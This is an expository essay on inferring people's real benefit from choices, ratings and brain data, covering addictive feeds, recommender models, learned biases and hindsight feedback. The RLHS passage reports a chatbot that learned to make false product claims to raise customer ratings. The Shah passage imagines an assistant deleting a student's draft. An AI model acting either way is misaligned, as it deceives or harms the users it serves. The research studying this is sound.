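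Without quiet evenings for comparison, an observer could not separate *h* from *c* using her choices. Her 88% would also fit an *h* of 0.76 and a *c* of 0.5, or an *h* of zero and a strong preference for the feed. Bernheim and Rangel (2005), in *From neuroscience to public policy*, hold that drug use is sometimes rational and sometimes a cue-triggered mistake, so an observer needs to know which occasions are which. They rely on neuroscience to distinguish the two. An economist can therefore fit the model to choices once he has made its crucial assumption, but that assumption comes from other evidence.

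A man who has given up smoking might reveal his preferences by avoiding the pub where he expects to smell tobacco. Such choices are good evidence of his preferences if he knows how strong his craving would be. But Kőszegi and Rabin cite a 2002 experiment by Louis Giordano and colleagues that casts doubt on whether people know this. Using real money and real drugs, the researchers asked long-term heroin addicts how much they would pay for a dose of a heroin substitute at a fixed time in the future. Addicts whose craving had recently been satisfied offered significantly less than those who were deprived, although the future dose was the same.

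Kőszegi and Rabin conclude that even experienced addicts underestimate a craving when they don't feel it. The deprived addicts may also have overestimated it. The offers show that the two groups valued the same dose differently, but not which group's valuation was more accurate. In either case, choices made without a craving may be mistaken, as may choices made during one.

### Feeds that are hard to leave

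*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a social media platform to a party host who sees that a guest has finished the potato chips. The guest may want more, or she may hope the host will move the bowl. The paper models a well-meaning platform that can observe how long people stay but not how much they benefit from staying.

A user views one item after another. At first she gets an average value of *v* from each. After every item there is a probability *q* that she is still interested. Once her interest has gone, further items are worth nothing to her, and each costs her *W*, the value of what she could be doing instead. She would like to leave at that point, but each item has a probability *p* of drawing her straight into the next one before she can decide. Kleinberg and colleagues call *p* the content's moreishness. The expected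 benefit of a visit, *S*, and the expected number of items she views, *T*, are

$$\mathbb{E}[S]=\frac{v-W}{1-q}-\frac{pW}{1-p} \qquad\qquad \mathbb{E}[T]=\frac{1}{1-q}+\frac{p}{1-p}$$

She decides in advance whether to visit, and stays away if the expected benefit is negative. Suppose *v* is 3 and *W* is 1. Four possible feeds then compare as follows:

| Feed | *q* | *p* | Average items viewed | Average benefit |
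|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Moreish | 0.5 | 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
| Absorbing | 0.75 | 0.5 | 5 | 7 |
| Very moreish | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0 (she stays away) | 0 |

She views five items per session on average on both the moreish and the absorbing feed, but the absorbing one benefits her seven times as much. More detailed records of session length wouldn't help distinguish the feeds, because swapping the values of *q* and *p* leaves the probability of every length unchanged.

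If a platform began with the plain feed and gradually made it more moreish, sessions would grow longer until *p* passed 0.8, when the user would suddenly stop coming. Kleinberg and colleagues compare this to an addict going cold turkey. They prove that if a platform can change only *p*, the value that gives the longest sessions leaves the user with no benefit.

Longer sessions can be a misleading sign of benefit even when the content isn't moreish. A long series of instructional videos may keep someone watching for an hour when a short one would have taught her the same thing. Moreishness isn't always bad. More moreish content may also be more valuable, so a moderate amount of moreishness can leave the user better off.

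Kleinberg and colleagues suggest telling the feeds apart by looking at who uses them. Suppose a user has something better to do, so her *W* is 1.5. Her expected benefit is −1.5 from the moreish feed and 4.5 from the absorbing one, so she gives up only the moreish one. A change that lengthens sessions but drives some people away has probably made the feed more moreish.

A platform could also interrupt the feed with a suggested break. Someone who is still interested will carry on, but someone who has failed to leave gets a chance to do so. If many people left after each break, that would suggest high moreishness. Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that such conclusions depend on the designer's view of what a break does, which the designer can't get from the data.

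In this model, benefit means benefit to system 2, whose preferences Kleinberg and colleagues treat as the person's actual ones. The model can represent the gap between how long someone stays and how long she would like to stay. To use visits as evidence of benefit, an observer must also assume that people decide to visit calmly and know how much good an average visit does them. A notification or a friend's link that draws someone in would break that assumption. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest treating heavy traffic from shared links as a sign of moreishness.

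### Return visits

Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, use the timing of later visits to separate the benefit of content from its impulsive appeal. Their idea is that impulsive appeal fades quickly, while content that is useful to someone goes on bringing her back. In a simple version, the rate at which she visits at time *t* is

$$\lambda(t)=\mu+\sum_{t_i<t}\Big[a_i\,e^{-(t-t_i)/\tau_1}+u_i\,e^{-(t-t_i)/\tau_2}\Big]$$

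where *μ* is her usual rate, *t_i* is when she viewed item *i*, *a_i* is the item's impulsive appeal and *u_i* its utility. The impulsive part fades over a time *τ₁*, which is shorter than *τ₂*.

Suppose *τ₁* is an hour and *τ₂* is a week. A day after she watches a video, the impulsive part has practically vanished, while the other part still has 87% of its strength. An observer can therefore estimate a video's utility mainly from visits a day or more later. In the model from *Learning to Suggest Breaks* (2022), people also visit more often when the content's utility is above a certain level and less often when it is below.

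If an app's main fault is that it keeps people up too late, return visits are probably better evidence of benefit than minutes watched. But the method assumes that lasting influences are good for a person, and addiction is a lasting influence. The model would give cocaine a high utility for the drug users in Rome because they kept going back to it, even though they often remembered it as unpleasant. The model can also undervalue something that works the first time. A video that shows a man how to fix his boiler may be very useful to him without giving him a reason to come back.

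### Learning the planner from examples

All these models specify a bias in advance, and specifying the wrong one can lead to harmful mistakes. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, give the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, but misses the deadline because he underestimated the work. If an assistant wrongly attributed his behaviour to hyperbolic discounting, it might infer that he enjoys writing late at night and delete his draft so that he could write it again.

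Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner from the behaviour itself. They used a neural network *f* with adjustable settings *θ*. Given an environment *w_i* and a reward function *R_i*, the network predicts a policy, and training searches for settings and rewards that bring the predictions close to the policies *π_i* that people actually follow:

$$\min_{\theta,\,R}\;\sum_i \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(w_i,R_i),\,\pi_i\big)$$

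where 𝓛 measures the mismatch. The person's good is *R*, and the network can in principle represent any systematic bias.

Any reward function is compatible with any behaviour under some planner, so Shah and colleagues needed further assumptions. They assumed that a person plans the same way in similar environments. For one method they also assumed that the researcher already knows the person's rewards in some tasks, and for the other they assumed that the person plans almost optimally.

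Shah and colleagues tested both methods on 12 kinds of simulated people in small mazes. Some were short-sighted, some gave in to temptation, and some misjudged risks, and half of them also chose with random errors. They scored each method by how much of the available reward a perfect planner would collect using the rewards the method had inferred. Averaged over all 12, the method with some known rewards scored 89.5%. The same kind of network scored 79.7% when they trained it to assume Boltzmann-rational behaviour and 67% when trained to assume perfect planning.

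Learning the bias was better than assuming the wrong one, but the neural network was an imperfect planner. For people who planned perfectly, an exact model of perfect planning scored 98.1%, while the two learned planners scored 86.9% and 86.2%. Shah and colleagues conclude that this loss outweighs the gain from learning. Their figures could also support a more favorable view of learning, because the exact model could fail badly when people planned differently. It scored only 8.7% for people who were Boltzmann-rational and averaged 71.9% over all 12 kinds of people.

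The second method depended heavily on the assumption that people plan almost optimally, which Shah and colleagues built in by first training the network to imitate perfect planners. When they left out that step, the score fell to about 3% or below. Without that step, the training can't distinguish someone who pursues a reward from someone who avoids its opposite.

Later work has studied how a known or learned bias can help an observer infer preferences. Besides the short-sighted person, *Human irrationality* describes an optimist who risks falling into the hole to reach the larger reward. An observer who knows her bias can infer her preference from the risk she takes. The 2025 proposal for supervised reward inference extends Shah and colleagues' method by using some known rewards.

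In simulations, researchers know the rewards because they wrote them. With a real person, they might assume that she wants to win a game and infer her planning errors from how she plays. But Shah and colleagues concede that people probably have different biases in different kinds of task. Her mistakes at chess, for example, may reveal little about how she responds when her phone buzzes.

### Which influence counts as the good

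To test how far choices support each model, we can keep its equations and fitted numbers the same and change only which influence is labeled as the person's good. If the new label changed any prediction about what she will do, an observer could use her choices to check which label was right.

These models would predict the same choices if we interpreted their parts differently. Suppose that *r₁* is the dieter's true utility and *r₂* is her conscience. She would still take the same route around the donut, but an assistant meant to help her should now bring her one. Alice's discounting could reflect what she cares about, and her plan to reach the cafe could be a mistake caused by anxiety. The smoker might admit what he wants only in his hot mode. Even the gambler might have correct beliefs and enjoy betting on tails after three heads.

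But the gambler's case differs from the others because anyone can check her belief by flipping the coin a thousand times. If tails is no more likely after three heads, an observer has a reason to call her bet a mistake without knowing anything about her feelings. No similar test can show whether keeping to her diet or enjoying donuts is better for the dieter. Most people would side with the diet, and they may be right, but they would be relying on a view about what matters in her life.

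None of these models can recover enjoyment that never affects choice, either. If two dieters make the same choices, the models will produce the same estimates for both, even if one loves every kale smoothie and the other has to force it down.

The models would not easily detect the cold-water volunteers' mistake either. The volunteers chose the longer, more painful trial calmly, without a cue or impulse pushing them towards it, so a model with two systems or two modes would treat the choice as a considered preference. The method Kőszegi and Rabin used for the gambler comes closest to detecting the mistake, because a misleading memory of pain is a kind of false belief. An economist could invite the volunteers to bet on which trial contained more pain. Anyone can see how a coin has landed, but the economist would need a record of how much pain the volunteers felt to settle this bet.

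## Models that add evidence other than choices

A researcher who has a record of someone's feelings as well as her choices can fit both with a single model. For the woman who decides each evening between a walk and the feed on her phone, a simple version has one equation for her choices and another for her ratings:

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{feed}\mid s)}{P(\text{walk}\mid s)}=(e_f-e_w)+w_s \qquad\qquad r_i=a+b\,e_i+\varepsilon_i$$

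Here *e_f* and *e_w* are how much she enjoys the feed and the walk, and *w_s* is wanting, meaning any further pull towards the feed in situation *s*, which is either a quiet evening or one with a notification. *r_i* is her rating of activity *i*, *a* and *b* describe how she uses the rating scale, with *b* positive, and *ε_i* is random error. Enjoyment affects both her choices and her ratings, but wanting affects only her choices.

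She opened the feed on 27% of quiet evenings and 88% of evenings with a notification, so the left side of the first equation is −1 on quiet evenings and +2 after a notification. The notification therefore adds 3 to the pull of the feed. But that leaves two equations with three unknowns, and many combinations fit:

| Explanation | *e_f* − *e_w* | Extra pull, quiet evening | Extra pull, notification |
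|---|---|---|---|
| The notification sets off a craving | −1 | 0 | 3 |
| Something keeps her off the feed on quiet evenings | 2 | −3 | 0 |
| Some of each | 0.5 | −1.5 | 1.5 |

In the second row, she enjoys the feed more than walking but thinks she should exercise, and the notification makes her forget that. We can't tell from her choices whether she follows her enjoyment on quiet evenings or on evenings with a notification.

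Suppose she rates how she feels during each activity from 0 to 100, and her ratings average 70 for walks and 60 for the feed. Since *b* is positive, she enjoys the walk more, which leaves only the first row of the table.

The ratings don't yet show how much more she enjoys the walk than the feed, because 10 points on her scale could correspond to any difference in the units of the choice equation. A third activity, reading her book, can fix the scale. She picks the walk over the book about 2.7 times as often as the reverse, which is a difference of 1 unit. If she also rates the book at 60, and her choice between the walk and the book depends only on enjoyment, then 10 points equal 1 unit. The feed is therefore 1 unit below the walk in enjoyment, and its extra pull is zero on quiet evenings and 3 units after a notification. Bernheim and Rangel's model of cues requires the assumption that her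 quiet evenings show her real preferences, but here the ratings provide evidence for it.

### What the joint model assumes

The model assumes that she uses the scale in the same way for both activities. If she is embarrassed about her phone and marks the feed down by 30 points every time, her true average for it is 90 and the model ranks the two activities in the wrong order. More ratings reduce random error but won't correct this bias. If her ratings vary with a standard deviation of 20 points, she needs about 32 ratings of each activity before a 10-point difference between the averages is twice its standard error.

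It also assumes that the notification doesn't change how much she enjoys the feed. The researcher can check this by comparing her ratings on evenings with and without a notification. If she rates the feed at 90 after a notification, perhaps because a friend has written to her, it is worth 2 more than the walk on those evenings. Her enjoyment would then explain her choices without any craving, much as the salt-deprived rats enjoyed the salt they approached.

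The evenings she rates may not be typical. She goes for a walk after only 12% of notifications, and those may be the evenings with the best weather. The researcher could toss a coin on some evenings to decide what she does, although an activity may feel different when somebody else chooses it.

Finally, *w_s* includes everything other than her actual enjoyment that moves her towards the feed, such as a craving, a habit, a sense of duty to reply to people or a mistaken forecast. Asking her to predict her ratings just before she chooses would separate some of these. If she predicts 90 for the feed and 70 for the walk after a notification, the expected difference is 2 units, which accounts for her choices, and her problem is a bad forecast. If she correctly predicts 60 for the feed and opens it anyway, a bad forecast can't be the explanation, and a craving becomes more likely.

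### Several feelings at once

The joint model treats enjoyment as a single quantity, but people usually have several feelings at once. Suppose the woman rates the feed at 80 for amusement and 30 for calm, and the walk at 50 for amusement and 80 for calm. The walk scores higher, 65 to 55, if both feelings count equally, but the feed scores higher, 67.5 to 57.5, if amusement counts for three quarters of the total.

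Bernheim and colleagues call this the aggregation problem. They argue that when researchers ask for one overall rating, people rely on the question's wording to decide how to weigh their feelings. Someone may take "happiness" to be mostly about amusement and "satisfaction" to be mostly about calm, so the two questions could produce opposite rankings of the same evenings. The weights affect the ranking only when feelings conflict. If the walk were both calmer and more amusing, it would rank higher whatever the weights.

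Their solution is to take the feelings from reports and the weights from choices. In their experiment on dividing money, Bernheim and colleagues asked 2,740 participants to rate each option on seven five-point scales. Five were for particular reactions: pride, guilt, financial satisfaction, and how fair and how unfair the division felt. The other two were for happiness and for satisfaction overall. Participants rated the options they had rejected as well as those they had chosen. The researchers then modelled the value of an option as a weighted sum of its ratings,

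$$v=\sum_k \beta_k x_k$$

where *x_k* is the rating of feeling *k* and *β_k* is its weight. They found the weights that best explained people's choices, using the same exponential formula as the Boltzmann-rational model.

With happiness and satisfaction ratings held fixed, moving guilt from the bottom of the scale to the top made people about 13 percentage points less likely to choose an option. The same change in financial satisfaction made them 28 points more likely to choose it. If people cared only about happiness and satisfaction, guilt would have had no such effect. Correcting for noisy ratings hardly changed the results. The happiness and satisfaction ratings seemed to reflect pleasant feelings such as pride more fully than unpleasant ones such as guilt, so an analysis of happiness alone would have missed part of what people cared about.

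Choices alone exaggerate the benefit of an imposed equal division. To measure by how much, the researchers converted their estimated values into dollars, using how value rose when a computer assigned people more money. By definition, \$4 assigned by the computer with no mention of an alternative was worth \$4. In one game, a participant could take \$2 and give her partner \$2, or take \$4 and give nothing. On average, choosing the \$4 was worth only \$2.31 to participants, while choosing the equal split was worth \$4.34. Across all seven games, the advantage of the more equal option was \$0.80 larger when people chose it than when the computer assigned it.

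The method makes several assumptions, and Bernheim and colleagues tested most of them. One is that people don't adjust their reported feelings to justify a choice they have already made. To test this, the researchers asked about 200 other people to report their feelings before choosing, and the reports were similar. The method also assumes that the weights are stable across situations, and weights estimated from games in which people could opt out predicted choices well in games in which they couldn't.

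The questionnaire might also have left out a feeling that mattered. If so, people would still tend to choose one kind of option after the model accounted for the seven ratings. The researchers tested for this by adding a constant to the model, and its estimated value was close to zero.

The same test on the woman with the phone would give a constant of 3 towards the feed on evenings with a notification. Under Bernheim and colleagues' method, that would indicate that the researcher had left out a feeling, whereas under the joint model it would count as wanting. The researcher could ask about more feelings, such as curiosity or the discomfort of ignoring a message, and see whether the constant shrinks. If it stayed at 3 no matter how many he added, craving would become the more plausible explanation.

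The method doesn't require people to forecast their feelings correctly. A researcher can estimate the weights from people's choices and the feelings they expect when they choose, then apply those weights to the feelings they report afterwards. The weights come from choices because Bernheim and colleagues count people as better off when they have the combination of feelings they want. If someone keeps choosing excitement over calm, the method gives excitement a high weight, so it can't show that she would enjoy her life more if she chose calm more often.

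### What people click and what they say they want

Social media companies can see what users click on and can also ask them what they want to see. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared these two kinds of evidence in a preregistered audit of Twitter. Twitter's algorithm ranked posts by predicted engagement, such as clicks and replies. Compared with a chronological feed, it amplified emotionally charged posts that were hostile to the other political side. Users said these posts made them feel worse about the other side, and they did not prefer the political posts the algorithm selected for them.

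In the joint model, engagement reflects enjoyment plus wanting. If an angry post draws five times as many replies as a photo of a friend's garden, a ranking by engagement puts the post first, even if most users would rather see the photo.

The audit is good evidence that engagement and stated preference differ for political posts, but it is weaker evidence about experienced utility, because saying that one wants to see a post is different from rating how it feels to read it. Someone may want news of a war that distresses her, or say that she wants less anger because that seems the respectable answer. She might also enjoy reading a post that makes her feel worse about her political opponents.

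Milli and colleagues also examined a ranking based on what users said they wanted. It showed users fewer angry, partisan and hostile posts, but it may have shown them more posts they already agreed with. A user satisfied with such a feed may still be worse informed, and neither her clicks nor her stated preferences would reveal this.

### Feedback after the outcome

When someone rates an AI model's advice at the end of a conversation, she usually doesn't know yet how the advice will turn out. Her rating depends on what she expects, and the model can influence her expectations. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, propose asking for the rating after showing the rater a simulated outcome. They compare two ways of valuing a conversation:

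$$\text{foresight: } \mathbb{E}_{s\sim b}[U(s)] \qquad\qquad \text{hindsight: } \mathbb{E}_{s\sim P}[U(s)]$$

Here *U(s)* is how well things turn out for the user if the true state of the world is *s*. Foresight averages *U(s)* over *b*, the user's beliefs after the conversation, while hindsight averages it over *P*, the probabilities given by a separate model of the world.

Suppose a customer wants a television with 8K resolution, and buying one is worth 1 to her if it has it and −1 if it doesn't. A chatbot falsely assures her that a certain set has it, and she becomes 95% confident. The foresight value of buying it is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90. A world model that has the real specifications but not the chatbot's claims gives a hindsight value of −1. The chatbot can raise the foresight value by lying, but its claims don't affect the simulation that produces the hindsight value. It therefore gains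 no hindsight value by trying to mislead her, even if the world model is sometimes wrong.

Liang and colleagues tested this with simulated customers, who chose one of three products or bought nothing. Only the chatbot could see each product's features. A purchase scored −1 if it failed the customer's requirement. Otherwise, its score was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying \$600 when the cheapest suitable product cost \$450 would score 0.75. Buying nothing scored zero.

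Training the chatbot on immediate ratings raised customers' satisfaction but lowered their average score until it was negative. The chatbot had learned to exaggerate and to make false claims about features. Training it on ratings given after a simulated outcome raised both satisfaction and scores, and the chatbot told a customer truthfully that none of the sets had 8K resolution. Results were similar for advice on restaurants and courses, and the chatbot trained with hindsight also did better in an online study with real participants.

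These scores measure whether people got what they asked for at a good price, not whether they enjoyed watching the television. Hindsight corrects false beliefs, such as the customer's belief about the resolution. But a person who only reads about a simulated outcome still has to imagine how it would feel, so her rating is closer to predicted utility, though it is better informed.

If she has lived through the outcome, her rating may also reveal a craving. The smoker outside the pub might say afterwards that the cigarette wasn't worth it. But a rating given afterwards measures remembered utility, which misled most of the cold-water volunteers. A system rewarded for their later judgements would learn to add the extra half-minute. It could also learn to end a dull evening with one very funny video, because the end of an episode strongly influences how people remember it.

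The timing of the question can reverse the answer. The man with amnesia would complain about the left-hand toaster if asked a minute after his shock, but not if asked the next morning. Developers who want to measure experienced utility therefore need ratings made during the experience or very soon after. Later ratings are better for finding out whether a purchase lasted or advice was accurate.

### Signals from the brain

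Asking people to rate an experience interrupts it, and they may not answer honestly. A brain measurement might avoid both problems. In *Neural Evidence and Behavioural Welfare Economics*, Zhu (2026) works out what such a measurement could add. The paper is conceptual, and its main results follow from short arguments. Zhu wrote it as an undergraduate at University College London, and it appeared in a peer-reviewed journal.

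Suppose two models of a person fit her choices equally well. Write *a* for her choices, *n* for the brain measurements and *M* for a model. The probability of the combined record is

$$P(a,n\mid M)=P(a\mid M)\,P(n\mid a,M)$$

The first factor is the same for both models, so the brain data, however much is collected, can tell them apart only if the models predict different measurements for the same choices.

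One model might attribute the 88% for the woman with the phone to a notification that makes the feed more enjoyable, and another to a craving that leaves her enjoyment unchanged. If a brain signal tracked her enjoyment, the first model would predict a stronger signal while she scrolled after a notification than on a quiet evening, and the second would predict no difference. A signal that tracked wanting could rise under either model, so it would not settle the question. The drugged rats' brains, for example, responded more strongly to cues for sugar, although the rats showed no sign of enjoying sugar more.

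Zhu requires that the signal track the same quantity across tasks and people, and that the researcher restrict in advance how the signal may relate to that quantity. A researcher who knows only that a stronger signal means more enjoyment can say that a person's enjoyment rose, but not by how much. To say that it doubled, the researcher would also need to know the scale.

Zhu applies this to Britain's Tobacco and Vapes Act 2026, which restricts tobacco sales according to the buyer's date of birth. Teenagers might start smoking as part of a consistent lifetime plan, or because cues push them into it. Both theories can predict the same rates of smoking, the same response to expected price changes and the same later wish to stop. They imply different learning signals in the brain, so brain data could in principle distinguish them. But existing studies mostly use animals or smokers looking at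 pictures of cigarettes, which isn't enough to measure those signals in the purchases that the law restricts.

Zhu's other main result is that no data on choices or brains can determine the standard of welfare. The standard appears nowhere in the equations that generate the data, so changing it leaves every prediction the same. Turning off notifications might serve someone's long-term aims but frustrate her short-term ones. A brain scan could help show that these aims conflict, but not which should prevail. The government's assessment of the tobacco law used health as its standard and valued each year of life in good health at £70,000, but no scan could show that this was the right standard.

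However, how much the woman enjoys the feed is a factual question, and Zhu's result doesn't rule out using brain data to help answer it. Scientists first have to find out which signal tracks enjoyment by comparing signals with ratings or with bodily reactions such as facial expressions. Once validated, a signal might be useful for people who can't speak, or for brief states that people describe badly afterwards. If the ratings used for validation were biased, the signal could have the same bias.

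### Can ratings measure enjoyment?

Most of these methods depend at some point on people's reports, so objections to measuring feelings apply to them too. *From Decision Utility to Experienced Utility* (Mitrouchev, 2023) reviews the conditions under which Kahneman and his co-authors proposed to add up momentary ratings.

One condition is that a person can rate very different experiences, such as a stubbed toe and a humiliating remark, on a single scale from bad to good. It isn't obvious that such experiences are comparable, but Kahneman argued that reporting the sign and strength of a feeling is much like reporting a colour or a smell. People can compare the loudness of two sounds even when the pitch differs, though they find it harder. He accepted that a single number simplifies what someone feels at a given moment, but thought this tolerable.

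His argument is persuasive for strong physical feelings and for comparisons between similar activities. It is less persuasive for an evening that is both amusing and worrying, where the aggregation problem arises. A researcher who is unsure could ask about amusement and worry separately and check whether the walk still ranks higher under every reasonable weighting.

Another condition is a stable neutral point. Mitrouchev gives the example of someone who used to love tuna but becomes rich, gets used to caviar and no longer enjoys tuna as much. Kahneman and his co-authors answered that the food that leaves this person feeling neutral may change, but the neutral feeling stays the same. If so, their lower rating for tuna is correct, because they enjoy it less. But they might instead have raised their standard for a 70, so that the same enjoyment now gets a lower number. We can't tell from ratings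 alone which happened. The problem is smaller when one person compares two activities within a few weeks, as the woman with the phone does.

A rating can also miss part of the experience. If a researcher asks her how the feed is, she may think about the posts and ignore her stiff neck or the worry she is trying to avoid. Her answer is more likely to include these if the researcher asks how she feels right now, without mentioning the feed. The colonoscopy patients may also have been afraid, or curious about the screen, and their discomfort ratings may not have captured those feelings.

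### Can episodes be scored separately?

Even accurate ratings don't show how much time a score should cover. Kahneman's method assumes that the order of momentary feelings doesn't affect their total. Mitrouchev objects with the example of John, who likes football and beer. If he plays first, the game scores 6 and the beer 7, for a total of 13. If he drinks first, the beer scores 5 and the game scores −3 because he is running on a full stomach, for a total of 2.

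This example is consistent with Kahneman's method. He claimed only that the same feelings in a different order would have the same total. Here, the order of the events changed how John felt during each of them, and the ratings already include that change. But the example shows that a researcher can't measure the value of a beer once and apply it in every context. Inverse reinforcement learning would have to treat "beer after football" and "beer before football" as different states with different rewards.

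Mitrouchev suggests that episodes can be scored separately when enough time has passed between them. Time may not be enough, because an experience can affect later ones through sleep, health or memory. Suppose the woman's walk is better than the feed by 10 points for half an hour, a gain of 5 point-hours. If an evening on the feed also makes her sleep badly and lowers her mood by 1 point for the next 14 waking hours, she loses another 14 point-hours, nearly three times as much. Ratings would have to continue through the next day to include this loss, and even then a change of 1 point is hard to detect among the ordinary ups and downs of a day.

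The half-hour ratings can therefore show which activity felt better while it lasted. To learn which habit would give her a more enjoyable year, a researcher would have to follow her for longer, and some effects might outlast any study.

### Which feelings should count

Kahneman's method also gives every moment equal weight. Mitrouchev doubts that this is always right, since a person may care more about her evenings than her mornings. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about all his future pain except pain on Tuesdays, and so would choose agony on Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. Parfit thought this irrational, because the day of the week is no reason to prefer more pain to less. Someone who accepts a harder morning to build willpower does have a reason, and her choice may be sensible even though it lowers her total enjoyment.

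Kahneman later changed his mind about which kind of utility is worth pursuing. In a 2018 interview that Mitrouchev quotes, he said he had become convinced that "people don't want to be happy" in his sense of enjoying each moment. He thought they wanted to be satisfied with the story they could tell about their lives. On that view, the volunteers who repeated the longer cold-water trial may have chosen well, because it left them with a better memory, even though they went through more pain. His change of mind doesn't affect the distinction he drew between the two kinds of utility.

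Mitrouchev argues that there is little significant evidence of a gap between decision utility and experienced utility. He cites a 2017 study in which Akay and colleagues compared the preferences of British households with their reported well-being. They found striking similarities on average, and most people's decisions were consistent with maximising their reported well-being.

That finding is compatible with large gaps in particular cases, because they can be lost in an average and reported well-being partly reflects memory. But studies of this kind can help an observer who sees only choices estimate how often people enjoy what they pursue. If he sees a family choose one town over another, he can reasonably guess that they will like it there. A study of households' general preferences provides much less evidence about the choices someone makes just after her phone buzzes, so he would still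 need to ask her how the evening felt.
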